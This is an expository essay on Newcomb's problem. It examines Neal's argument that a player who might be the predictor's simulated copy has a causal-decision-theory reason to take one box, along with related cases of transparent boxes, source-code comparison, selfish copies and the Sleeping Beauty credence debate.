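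Two-boxers can no longer rely on the argument that a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise taking both. Neal points out that the friend may not exist if the player is the copy. He thinks a friend who does exist and understands the situation would advise one-boxing. This is right if the friend is as unsure as the player about whether the room is real. A friend who knew the room was real would still advise taking both boxes, but the player can't assume it has such a friend.

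The player would earn $1,001,000 if the copy took one box and the paid player took both, but to carry out this plan it would have to know which instance it was. Jeff Erickson suggested the plan, not very seriously, in the comments on Aaronson's post. Aaronson replied that the real player will take only one box, just like the simulated one.

### What the argument takes for granted

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether something has a mind depends on how it works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person thinking is itself a conscious person, whose thoughts are indistinguishable from the original's. Someone who rejects functionalism might think the simulation would have no experiences, and could reason, "I am conscious, so I am not the copy." Neal thinks such a player should treat the prediction as if it were made without a copy,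 in which case CDT would recommend two-boxing.

However, the player would have to be very sure that functionalism is false. If it gives functionalism a 1% chance and divides this equally between being the copy and being the paid player, its credence that it is the copy is 0.5%, about five times the threshold.

Cooper and colleagues mention a view on which the predictor need not run a simulation. If the player thinks something will act exactly as the player does, perhaps it should treat that thing as an exact copy of itself, whatever the thing is made of. The player might then think it could be the prediction in the predictor's mind. This view would make the copy argument apply much more widely, but it assumes more than functionalism does. A forecast can match a person's choice without containing anything that deliberates, and it is hard to see how a deliberating player could suspect that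 it was such a forecast.

The argument also requires the copy to care about the paid player's money, because the copy itself receives nothing. Aaronson stipulates that it does, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail here. Finally, the argument assumes that there is a paid player. Neal says that anyone who knew the predictor could simulate thoughts would have good reason to worry that the whole scenario was simulated and nobody would ever get any money, but he sets this possibility aside.

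### Forecasts from group statistics

A predictor can predict choices fairly well without simulating anybody. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps also in how they tend to approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor may have access to church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The players do not know which of these it uses, but they know that its forecasts are right 80% of the time.

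This procedure does not run the player's deliberation in advance. Only one instance of the player exists, so it knows that it is the one being paid and that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing and EDT recommends one-boxing, as in the standard problem.

Neal sides with CDT in this case. Some common influence, such as a shared upbringing, may affect both the player's choice and the earlier choices from which the predictor learned. Neal thinks that if the player knew exactly what this influence was, it should clearly take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible influence, he concludes that the player should also take both when it does not know what the influence is.

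He compares this with a story by the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a gene and the player can take a test to learn which variant it has. Pollock holds that the player should take both boxes after either result, and so should take both without the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the test changes the problem. Before the test, the player's choice is evidence about what is in the box, and afterwards it is not. Assuming this makes no difference would beg the question against EDT.

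Whether or not Ahmed's reply succeeds, the same reasoning would not support two-boxing if the predictor ran a copy of the player. The player would have a causal reason to take both boxes if it learned that it was the one being paid, but to take only one if it learned that it was the copy. Neither act is best in both cases, so CDT has to weigh the cases by their probabilities.

Neal uses the two kinds of predictor to defend CDT. Many people feel that one-boxing is obviously right when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only a copy can make the predictor that accurate, CDT recommends one-boxing too, so the feeling is no evidence against CDT. At the lower accuracies that group statistics can provide, Neal thinks careful reflection favours two-boxing. This is a strong reply to anyone who, like Nozick, thinks opinions divide only when the predictor is almost certain to be right. It is a weaker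 reply to someone who would take one box in the Norwegian and Italian town, because the theories disagree there and no copy is involved.

CDT can also recommend one-boxing to a player who merely suspects that the predictor simulates thoughts. Neal does not consider such players. He assumes that the player knows whether the predictor simulates thoughts, or can infer it from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose a player is 99% sure that the predictor uses only group statistics, and thinks that if it simulates thoughts instead, the player is as likely to be a copy as not. The player's probability of being a copy is then 0.5%, which is above the threshold of 1 in 1,001, so CDT recommends one-boxing. A CDT player therefore needs to know a good deal about the predictor's method to be confident of two-boxing.

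### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

A player who may be the copy does not know whether it will be paid or whether the predictor has already filled the real box. Neal thinks only a copy could make a predictor nearly perfect. So if this ignorance violates his condition (j), on the player's knowledge of the set-up, then in his view no Newcomb's problem has a nearly perfect predictor. Bermúdez's definition also excludes the case, since EDT and CDT recommend the same choice in it.

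To someone watching from outside, the arrangement looks exactly like Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box before the paid player chooses, and nobody changes the contents afterwards. It involves no backward causation, which Nozick explicitly set aside. He did not forbid any particular method of prediction, and running a copy is an obvious one. In 1979 David Lewis called simulation "the potentially predictive process par excellence" and suggested making a replica of him, atom by atom if necessary, to see whether it took its thousand. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and several others discussed such replicas without noticing that the player might be one.

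Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem is a precedent for keeping the name "Newcomb" when the player is unsure whether the predictor has moved. The CDT player in that problem has reason to keep changing its mind, but a player that might be a copy does not, because Neal assumes that its choice is no evidence about which instance it is. Its credence that it is the copy stays at one half whichever option it leans toward, and CDT consistently recommends one-boxing.

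Whether the copy case counts as Newcomb's problem matters mainly for what each side can claim. If it does, CDT no longer always recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If it doesn't, critics of CDT who appeal to a nearly perfect predictor have to either explain how the predictor could be so accurate without running a copy or settle for a less accurate one, since EDT and CDT already disagree at an accuracy of 51%. Neal accepts that the copy case cannot directly show which theory is correct, because both give the same advice in it.

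## Whether the player can find out that it is the copy

A player who could tell whether it was the copy could earn the full $1,001,000, but only by making the forecast wrong. If the predictor is almost never wrong, very few of the players it has faced can have had a reliable way to tell.

### Looking for a difference

Because Neal's predictor simulates the room too, both instances see the same desk, pencil and boxes. An observation can help the player tell which instance it is only if one instance was more likely than the other to make it. Suppose the player starts with a credence of one half that it is the copy, then observes something L times as likely for the paid player as for the copy. Its credence that it is the copy becomes 1/(1 + L), which is still one half if L is 1.

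Weak evidence is not enough to change the choice, because L must exceed 1,000 to bring the player's credence that it is the copy below CDT's threshold of 1/1,001. If 99% of simulated rooms contain a visible flaw and real rooms never do, a player who searches and finds none has an L of 100. Its credence that it is the copy falls to about 1%, which is still ten times the threshold.

A program is less able to find out whether it is the copy than a person searching for flaws. If both runs use the same code and receive the same input, they go through the same steps, so any test the program performs gives the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. The program needs some difference between the runs, and it also needs to know which run has which feature. If one room has green walls and the other has blue, a player who sees green learns nothing about whether it is the copy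 unless it knows which colour the predictor gave the copy.

The predictor cannot avoid a difference in timing, because the copy has to finish first. Neal adds that the predictor could slow time for the paid player with a strong gravitational field instead of speeding up the simulation, though this is utterly impractical. The player would not notice either change from inside, since a simulated clock speeds up along with the simulated thoughts. A player who knew when the paid run was due to start could use a clock outside the room to tell which run it was in, but the sealed room keeps out any such signal.

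The player might instead try to work out which simulations the predictor would find worth running. In a comment on *Newcomb Variant*, a forum post by lsusr (2023), Vladimir Nesov points out that the predictor could respond by altering the copy so that this reasoning always concludes "I am real". The altered copy would not be a faithful simulation, but it could still show how the paid player would behave after reaching that conclusion. Nesov suggests that the copy might keep trying to detect its situation while the predictor tries to prevent this, although he thinks the two might do better by understanding each other well enough to bargain. A player that knows the predictor can interfere like this has little reason to trust a test indicating that it is real.

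### When both boxes are transparent

If both boxes are transparent, the player sees whether the million is there before it chooses. Neal notes that supporters of EDT and CDT widely agree that the player should then take both boxes. But a predictor that runs a copy has to show the copy something before deciding what to put in the real box. These contents are only hypothetical, so a player who sees a million dollars might be the copy and cannot conclude that there is a million to collect.

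Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes four policies. The last column gives the real contents if the predictor tests the player's response to both a full and an empty box:

| Policy | On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Real contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | Both boxes | Both boxes | Nothing |
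| Conformist | One box | Both boxes | Default |
| Rebel | Both boxes | One box | Default |

The predictor needs a default because accuracy can't determine its forecast for a conformist, who does whatever is predicted, or a rebel, who does the opposite. Drescher finds an empty box the more natural default.

Under one scheme, the predictor always runs two copies, one that sees a full box and one that sees an empty box. There are then two copies and one paid player, and Drescher puts the probability of being a copy at 2/3. If the player thought the real box equally likely to be full or empty, seeing the million does not change this probability, because one of the two copies is certain to see the million and the paid player has a 1/2 chance of seeing it. If the player's prior probability that the real box is full is f, its credence that it is a copy after seeing a full box is 1/(1 + f), which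 is never less than 1/2.

Drescher argues that CDT will recommend one-boxing because the possible gain is 1,000 times the possible loss. The calculation also depends on the other copy, because with an empty default the predictor fills the box only if both copies take one box. If the player gives a full box a probability of one half, it must think the other copy at least that likely to one-box. The expected advantage of one-boxing is then at least

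2/3 × 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/3 × $1,000 = $333,000.

The same figure applies to a player who sees an empty box. Under CDT, this player should leave the $1,000 and take the empty box, because the player is probably a copy whose choice helps to put $1 million in the real box. A player who is sure that the other copy will two-box does not have this reason. Drescher is unsure whether a player can assume, under either theory, that its copies will all choose alike. Under this scheme, the CDT argument works only if there is at least some chance that they will.

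The predictor can save computation by sometimes running only one copy. It picks the box's contents at random, either a million or nothing, and shows the box to a copy. If the copy one-boxes on seeing the million, or two-boxes on seeing an empty box, the predictor stops and uses those contents. Otherwise it runs a second copy with the other contents. Drescher lists five cases: a copy and a paid player if the predictor stops early, and two copies and a paid player if it does not. Thirding, which gives more weight to possibilities with more instances, makes the probability of being a copy 3/5. Halfing, which does not give this extra weight, averages 1/2 and 2/3 to get 7/12.

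These figures assume that the player has no idea what it will do. A player who knows its own policy can learn more from the boxes. If the predictor is never wrong, a real player who is a firm one-boxer always finds the box full, so one who sees it empty must be a copy. If a firm one-boxer sees the million, its credence that it is a copy is one half under both schemes. Drescher worries that this extra confidence in being real could make two-boxing attractive again and undermine the player's resolve. But one half is far above the threshold, so CDT still recommends one-boxing.

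lsusr's puzzle has the same feature, with smaller sums. The player opens one box and may then open another. If the predictor forecasts that a player who finds $100 in the first box will go on to open the second, it leaves both empty. Otherwise it puts $100 in each. A player who finds $100 and then opens the second box cannot be the paid player if the forecast is always right. lsusr concludes that the player should leave the second box shut, because opening it would end the simulation and kill the player. A commenter named Elias objected that opening the box does not change which instance the player is, and only reveals it. This seems right, and another commenter, Ben, had a better reason for leaving the box shut. The simulation will end whatever the copy does, but by leaving the box shut it can pass money to the paid player.

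A predictor can also accidentally reveal whether the player is the copy. Drescher considers a predictor that discourages rebels by leaving both of their boxes empty, including the one that normally holds $1,000. No copy sees two empty boxes, so a rebel who sees them knows that it is the paid player.

### What the predictor tells the copy

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor tells the player that it has already filled the boxes. The forum post *Omega lies* (Omega is a common nickname for the predictor) points out that this is false when the predictor says it to a copy. The predictor is supposed to be completely trustworthy, yet its forecast depends on the copy believing the false statement. If the predictor makes its forecast without running a copy, it lies to no one, but it still has to estimate how the player would react to believing a false statement.

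One reader replied that the predictor is telling the truth about the simulated world. There may well be simulated boxes, and they may already have something in them. But the predictor also says that the contents depend on a forecast of the player's choice, and no forecast exists yet when the copy hears this.

Another reader proposed repairing this by having the predictor announce that either it is simulating the player to see how the player responds, or this is reality and it has already predicted the response. The announcement is true whichever instance hears it, and because both hear the same words, the player cannot work out from them which instance it is. The reader thought the problem would be "essentially the same".

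The honest announcement makes little difference to an EDT player, which one-boxes with or without it. For a CDT player it can be worth almost a million dollars. If the player and its copy both believe that the boxes are already filled, each takes two and the paid player gets $1,000. If they hear the announcement instead, each takes one and the paid player gets $1,000,000. A player who already knows how the predictor works ignores the announcement, because it expects to hear that the boxes are full or empty whether or not that is true.

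Readers of *Omega lies* raised other difficulties. One thought that a player who might choose at random would have to be simulated many times, which would make it much more likely to be a copy. Another replied that one simulation is enough if the world is deterministic and the predictor knows the player's full state. A third thought that a player told it had a 50% chance of being a simulation that would end once it answered might change its priorities and try to withhold its answer. The predictor can then forecast accurately only if it makes the same announcement to the paid player, who may choose differently than in the standard problem.

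Like copying, Neal's statistical method involves deception. To learn how different groups choose, the predictor first has to watch people who believe they are facing a predictor of known accuracy. It has no such accuracy yet, so it has to fake the evidence, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past players. A player in the later, genuine problem might wonder whether it is one of these test subjects. This would not give it a causal reason to one-box, because a test subject's choice affects only the forecasts for other people, and Neal stipulates that players do not care what other people receive.

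### Comparing source code

A program may be able to rule out being the copy by reading code. Suppose the predictor announces that it ran a program following timeless decision theory (TDT), and filled the opaque box if that program took one box. Under TDT, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, a player chooses as if it were determining the output of every instance of its own reasoning. A player following causal decision theory (CDT) knows that the predictor simulated a different program and can work out that this program took one box, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A TDT player might be the simulated program, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

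Now suppose there are two TDT programs, Alice and Bob. Their code is identical except for a comment giving the program's name, which has no effect on how it runs. The predictor shows the player the code it simulated, which is Alice's. Alice finds that it matches her own code exactly, but her copy finds the same, so the match does not tell her which of them she is. Bob sees a different name in the comment and can conclude that he is not the copy.

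This proof relies on the predictor's statements being true. If the predictor is willing to lie to copies, it could run a copy of Bob and show it Alice's code. The predictor could also withhold the code and say only that it picked some program that follows TDT, and then neither Alice nor Bob could rule out being the copy.

Bob can use the mismatch to take both boxes and earn an extra $1,000. But he would do badly in other problems if he treated every difference in code as a sign that another program's choice had nothing to do with his own. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Programs that cooperated only with exact duplicates would defect against each other if their code differed only in a comment, or if one converted dollars into yen before making otherwise identical calculations.

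Exact identity is therefore a poor test of whether two programs will choose alike. One reader of *Omega lies* makes a similar point with the expressions 1+1, 2 and 1+1+1−1, which look different but always give the same result. Bob can handle both cases by comparing the problems as well as the programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, he and Alice each face a program that differs from their own only in a comment, so their positions are the same. In the Newcomb case, Alice's copy saw code that matched its own, but Bob saw code that differed from his, so he can two-box without implying that the copy did.

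Another reader of the post thinks this is a general problem for CDT, which would need a way to find the player's copies in the world. It is unclear whether an imprecise or encrypted simulation should count as a copy, or why a simulation should count when other kinds of prediction do not. The reader prefers to estimate how strongly the player's choice is logically correlated with something else, which does not require deciding whether that thing is a copy. Someone else replied that nobody has a working method for this either. CDT has less need of such a method if the player only wants to know whether its own run determines what goes in the box. Bob's comment is good evidence about that, however closely he and Alice resemble each other.

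### Whether anyone is paid

Even a player who was sure it was a copy would not know whether a paid player existed. The predictor might be running simulations out of curiosity, with no intention of filling a real box.

Neal raises this possibility only to set it aside, but it is easy to include. If nobody is paid, both choices earn the same amount, so this case adds nothing to the advantage of either. Suppose the player thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody is paid, and divides the remaining 10% equally between being the paid player and being a copy whose choice fills a real box. CDT's advantage for one-boxing is then

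0.05 × $1,000,000 − 0.05 × $1,000 = $49,950.

This is a tenth of the original figure, but the recommendation is the same. More unpaid simulations would shrink the advantage further without reversing it, because every paid player still has a copy whose choice determines what is in the player's box.

In comments on lsusr's post, Nesov raises a stranger possibility, that the player may be purely hypothetical, with nobody running it. A predictor can sometimes prove what a program will do without executing it, and Nesov thinks the player inside such a hypothetical could not tell whether it was being run. This assumes that a computation exists in some sense even if nothing carries it out, which goes well beyond the functionalism that Neal relies on. If the assumption is true, a CDT player still has a reason to take one box, provided it regards its hypothetical choice as a cause of the predictor's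 conclusion.

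## Whose payment the copy cares about

If a player may be the copy, CDT recommends one-boxing only if the copy wants the paid player to have the money. The copy receives nothing itself, and Neal presumes that it will cease to exist soon after it chooses, whichever boxes it takes. If the copy cares only about what happens to itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about. A player that cares only about itself should therefore choose as if it were certain to be the paid player. Neal notes that EDT then recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing, for the usual reasons.

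Under CDT, one-boxing costs this player $1,000 if it is the paid player and gains it nothing if it is the copy. EDT again recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. Because CDT and EDT recommend different choices, the case meets Bermúdez's definition of Newcomb's problem, which it did not when the copy was unselfish.

### How much the copy has to care

A copy might care about the paid player a little. Write s for the player's credence that it is the copy. Let c now stand for the value the copy places on a dollar going to the paid player, as a fraction of the value it would place on a dollar of its own. If the player is the copy, one-boxing puts a million in the real box, which is worth c × $1,000,000 to it. If it is the paid player, one-boxing costs it $1,000. CDT recommends one-boxing when

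s × c × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is the same as c > (1 − s) / (1,000 × s).

| Credence that it is the copy | CDT recommends one-boxing if c is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.099 |
| 0.5% | 0.199 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 |

If the player thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the paid player, it only has to care more about the paid player getting $1,000 than about getting $1 itself to prefer taking one box. Many people care that much about a stranger. If its credence that it is the copy is 1%, it has to value a dollar for the paid player at about ten cents of its own money. If that credence is below 1/1,001, it prefers taking both boxes even if it values the paid player's money as much as its own.

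These thresholds are low partly because the copy has nothing to lose. In the forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, the simulated players do have something to lose. The original player gets $10 if she presses "sim" and $9 if she does not, while each simulated player gets $2 or $1. Each player cares only about her own money. If the copy in Newcomb's problem could likewise keep $1,000 for itself by taking both boxes, two-boxing would gain the player $1,000 whichever instance it was. CDT would then recommend one-boxing only if s × c were above 0.001, so at even credence c would have to be above 0.002.

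The formula multiplies credence by concern, so you cannot tell from a player's choices which of the two is low. Whatever the prizes, a player with a credence of one half and a c of 0.01 makes the same choice as one with a credence of 1/101 that cares about the paid player as much as itself. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes a similar point about five copies of a person who bet on a number. If the copies care more about the winnings of those with greater mass, they bet as though they thought they were more likely to be one of those copies.

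### Reasons for the copy to care

Aaronson assumes that the copy cares about the real player's payment. A reader had objected that a player in a simulated world cannot rely on the boxes' contents being fixed, since the simulator could decide what was in them after the player chose. Aaronson replied that the player's goal, "by assumption", is still to maximise the earnings of the player in the real world, where boxes obey ordinary physical laws. In a later essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he describes the two instances as "tethered together" and having common interests. The assumption makes the problem well defined, but it gives a selfish copy no reason to adopt that goal.

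Neal also began by assuming that the simulated player has sympathy for the real one. He argued for this in a later paper. The copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the paid player's, and the copy is never sure that it isn't the paid player, so Neal thinks it would be "bizarre" for it to have no sympathy. His conditions for the standard problem rule out any concern for what other participants receive, so he must regard the paid player as closer to the copy than another participant would be.

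In a footnote, Neal doubts that a copy's indifference is coherent. It would require a concern for "me" that is separate from any concern for people who resemble me, however closely. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so a concern this narrow would also exclude my future self. Since decisions affect only the future, an egoist who did not care about its future self would have no selfish reason to choose anything.

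Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, accepts part of this. He says that even a selfish agent must value a sufficiently close future version of itself, or it could not be said to reach decisions at all. But he thinks there are different ways to decide which future versions count, such as physical or psychological continuity. Under both of his definitions, a selfish person does not value a duplicate when both of them exist.

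An egoist can therefore answer Neal's argument. The copy and the paid player both continue from the person who was in the examination room, but neither is a later stage of the other. The copy can care about its own next five minutes without caring about the paid player's bank balance. Neal has shown that an egoist needs some account of which future people count as itself, but not that the account must include the paid player.

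Uncertainty about which instance it is also doesn't force the player to care about both. It can want money if it is the paid player and want nothing for the paid player if it is the copy. Neal describes this attitude when he works out what an indifferent player should do. His milder claim, that such indifference would be bizarre, is more convincing. It may also be all he needs, since a player who thinks it is equally likely to be either instance needs only a tiny amount of sympathy to favor one-boxing.

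Armstrong adds that selfishness is unstable, because agents that can change their definition of it will want to. For example, a selfish player who knew about the scan beforehand would want any copy to care about the paid player, because it expects to spend the money later. If the player could acquire this concern before the scan, the copy would inherit it and one-box. CDT recommends the change, because it would causally affect what goes into the box. A selfish player who first considers the matter in front of the boxes is too late to make this change.

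### Goals that do not mention "me"

Sympathy is unnecessary if the player's goal does not refer to the player. Armstrong illustrates the difference with two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They express their beliefs in the same words but want different things, as do two copies that both want "everything to me!" But two copies of an agent devoted to making paperclips, or to increasing shareholder value, agree about which outcomes are better. If such an agent needs money for its cause, c is 1.

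Neal's 2006 paper gives the example of a player who always intended to give the money to charity. As the copy, this player still wants the charity to receive a million dollars, no matter who donates it, and so will one-box. A player who wants the predictor to pay out as much real money as possible will also one-box. But if a player wants to maximize its own wealth, or its enjoyment of the rest of its own life, the copy cannot advance that goal by filling the box.

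Cooper and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a single utility function, which assigns a value to each way the whole problem can end. Every simulation of the agent therefore works towards the same result. Their theorems about when CDT can recommend the best policy in advance do not cover copies that each want the money for themselves.

A program's designer can choose its goal. The forum post on simulation-aware CDT suggested that a designer would want the copy to care about its real-world counterpart. This makes sense if the designer collects the winnings. If the predictor runs accurate copies, a CDT program that cares only about its own instance earns $1,000, while one that cares about the designer's total earns $1,000,000. Choosing the goal this way is less help to human players, because their goals are already set.

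### A copy with different goals

The argument still fails for a player with a goal about the outside world if the predictor gives the copy a different goal. Suppose that the paid player wants money for a hospital. The predictor simulates a player that makes decisions by the same procedure but wants money for a museum. It tells both players that one of them is a simulation, that they have different causes, and that the winnings will go to the paid player's cause. The sums are the same for both, so the museum player's choice is a good guide to the hospital player's.

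Neither player has a causal reason to one-box. If it is the paid player, one-boxing loses $1,000 for the recipient it values. If it is the simulation, one-boxing sends a million dollars to a recipient it does not value, so c is zero. Under CDT both players take both boxes, the forecast is correct, and the hospital gets $1,000. If the hospital player also knew that the simulation wanted money for a museum, it could conclude that it was the paid player, and s would be zero as well. A program paired with a randomly drawn program can face the same difficulty without interference, because the two may have different goals from the start.

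The forum post *Decision Theories* describes the same behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma between two collaborators. A CDT player defects against a copy that has a different goal but the same decision theory, even though it could prove that both will make the same decision. The proof makes no difference because CDT treats the other player's decision as fixed.

Under TDT and some related theories, the player chooses the output of its decision procedure instead of a single act. One of these theories is FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. They compare two instances of the same function to calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other.

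An FDT player asks what would happen if the function returned a different act, which would also change everything that depends on the function's output, including what the simulation does. The hospital player using FDT therefore compares the function returning one-boxing, which earns the hospital $1,000,000, with it returning two-boxing, which earns the hospital $1,000. The player does not need to care about the museum or suspect that it is the simulation. It would take one box even if it were certain that it was the paid player.

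Goals are one of the function's inputs, so the hospital player and the museum player have different inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that a function cannot return different outputs for the same input therefore works only if the procedure ignores this difference, for example by converting every problem into a table of values before choosing. If the museum needed $1,000 and had no use for more, its table would be different, and its player would make sure of getting the $1,000. The predictor would then learn little about the hospital player from the museum player.

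The predictor must also be able to change the goal without changing the procedure. *Decision Theories* mentions that an algorithm's goals are often implicit rather than a separate input, as in a chess program that picks moves that help it win. People may be more like the chess program, so someone who no longer cared about the hospital might also think about the boxes differently.

A more general difficulty is that FDT requires reasoning about logical impossibilities. If the procedure returns one-boxing for a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so asking what would have happened if it had returned two-boxing is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They consider the problem technical, since mathematicians reason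 comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. But without such an account, it is hard to say how much the museum player's reasoning must differ before FDT should treat its choice as independent.

Armstrong proposes a way for players with different goals to coordinate without being identical. They look for a belief about how their decisions are linked that will come true if they both hold it. Suppose that both players believe they will choose alike, and neither knows which of them is the simulation. Each player's cause then has an even chance of receiving $1,000,000 if both one-box, or $1,000 if both two-box, so both one-box and the belief comes true. If they believed instead that they would choose differently, each would expect to win $1,001,000 by two-boxing if it were the paid player, so both would two-box and the belief would be false. Armstrong notes that a CDT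 player will not cooperate in this way, and that others would be foolish to cooperate with it.

The predictor can defeat all these replies by also changing the copy's procedure. A reader of *Decision Theories* imagined a CDT program that rewrites itself over a year to follow TDT, while the predictor fills the box according to the theory the program followed a year earlier. The reader worried that the program would now take one box and find it empty. The post's author replied that a TDT player who knew the predictor had simulated a CDT algorithm would take both boxes, even if that algorithm was an earlier version of the player.

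A CDT player has to be very confident that the predictor has changed the copy's goals before it should two-box. Suppose that it thinks it is equally likely to be either instance, and let f be the probability that the predictor left the copy's goals alone. If it cares fully about the paid player's money in that case, and not at all otherwise, the advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × f × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000,

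which is positive when f is greater than 0.001. Even a player who is 90% sure that the predictor changed the goals should one-box, with an expected advantage of $49,500.

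## How likely the player is to be the copy

A player who knows that the predictor runs exactly one copy can have a credence of one half that it is the copy. If the predictor runs a copy only some of the time, the player does not know how many instances of itself there are, and philosophers disagree about what its credence should be. Most of their arguments concern the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman forgets having woken up.

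### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this beforehand and cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

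Elga (2000) gives two quick answers for the probability of heads when Beauty wakes in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. The first is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty always knew that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the toss by waking. The second is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

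Elga defends 1/3 with an argument that does not depend on repetition. When Beauty wakes, it may be Monday with heads, Monday with tails, or Tuesday with tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails possibilities are equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2. The researchers need the coin only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, so they could toss it after Monday's waking, and she would then be predicting a fair toss. The two Monday possibilities are therefore equally probable, and all three get 1/3.

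David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2, because Beauty gains no relevant new information. Elga agrees that she learns nothing new about what the world is like, but he thinks her credence should change because her position in time now matters to the question. If it is Tuesday, the coin cannot have landed heads. He accepts the odd consequence that on Sunday, Beauty is certain she will rationally lower her credence in heads on Monday, yet she should not lower it in advance.

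The argument is still going on. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) quotes Bostrom's 2007 verdict that neither side had gained "a decisive advantage". *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports 1/3 and argues that being awake is relevant information, since an outsider who met Beauty awake would lower his credence in heads to 1/3. This holds if the outsider is equally likely to visit on either day, because he would always find her awake after tails but only half the time after heads. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 but describes 1/3 as the dominant position.

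Thirding and halfing are general rules that give 1/3 and 1/2 in this example but other fractions in other cases. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines thirding as follows. The player's credence that it is in a given position is the expected number of times it is there, divided by the expected number of times it receives the same input anywhere. Halfing counts each possible course of events once, however many times the player chooses in it. If the player is certain to receive the input at least once, each course of events keeps its original probability, which halfers usually split evenly among the player's instances in it.

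### A predictor that sometimes runs a copy

Cooper and colleagues' model of a 75% accurate predictor has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor ignores the player and fills the opaque box with probability one half. If it lands tails, the predictor runs a copy of the player and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. The predictor is right half the time after heads and always after tails, so it is right 75% of the time overall.

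The player may be in any of three positions:

| Position | Expected number of instances | Credence by thirding | Credence by halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid player, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Paid player, after tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Copy, after tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The player's credence that it is the copy is 1/3 by thirding and 1/4 by halfing. CDT then gives one-boxing an expected advantage of

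- Thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $332,667
- Halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250

CDT recommends one-boxing either way, and one-boxing is also the best policy in advance.

Elga's argument about Monday is harder to apply here. The researchers could toss their coin after Beauty wakes on Monday, because she wakes then however it lands. The paid player also exists however the coin lands, but the predictor has to toss the coin before filling the box, and so before the paid player chooses.

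A thirder could appeal to a bystander instead. A bystander who knows they are in the real room should think there is a 50% chance that the predictor ran a copy. If the player learns that it is the paid player, it knows everything relevant that the bystander knows, so it seems that the two should agree. A thirder does agree with the bystander, because thirding makes being paid with a copy and being paid without one equally probable. A halfer who updates in the usual way ends up with a credence of (1/4) / (3/4), or 1/3, that there was a copy. Double halfers keep their credence in a copy at one half even after learning which instance they are, so they agree with the bystander, but they have to give up the usual rule for updating on evidence.

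### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose now that the predictor runs a copy with probability s, and otherwise fills the box with probability one half. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, which equals (1 + s)/2. Judged in advance, the two policies are worth:

- One-boxing: (1 + s)/2 × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − s)/2 × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better by s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so it is the best policy to choose in advance when s is above 0.001. When s is exactly 0.001, the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, which is EDT's threshold in the standard problem.

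There is always one paid player, and the expected number of copies is s. By thirding, the player's credence that it is the copy is therefore s/(1 + s), and its credence that it is the paid player is 1/(1 + s). The expected advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

(s × $1,000,000 − $1,000) / (1 + s).

The numerator is the advantage of one-boxing as calculated in advance. Dividing it by 1 + s makes it smaller but cannot change its sign, so a CDT player that uses thirding switches to one-boxing at exactly s = 0.001.

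By halfing, the credence that it is the copy is s/2. CDT then recommends one-boxing when

s/2 × $1,000,000 > (1 − s/2) × $1,000,

which simplifies to s > 2/1,001, or about 0.002. The predictor must be about 50.1% accurate before this player takes one box.

Between these thresholds, the two rules lead to different choices. If s is 0.0015, one-boxing is better by $500 when judged in advance and by $499 under CDT with thirding. Under CDT with halfing, it is worse by $249, so the player takes both boxes and gives up $500 on average.

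This range is narrow only because the prize is so large. If the 75% accurate predictor puts $2,500 in the opaque box instead of $1 million, one-boxing is worth $1,875 in advance and two-boxing $1,625. CDT with thirding favours one-boxing by $167, but CDT with halfing favours two-boxing by $125.

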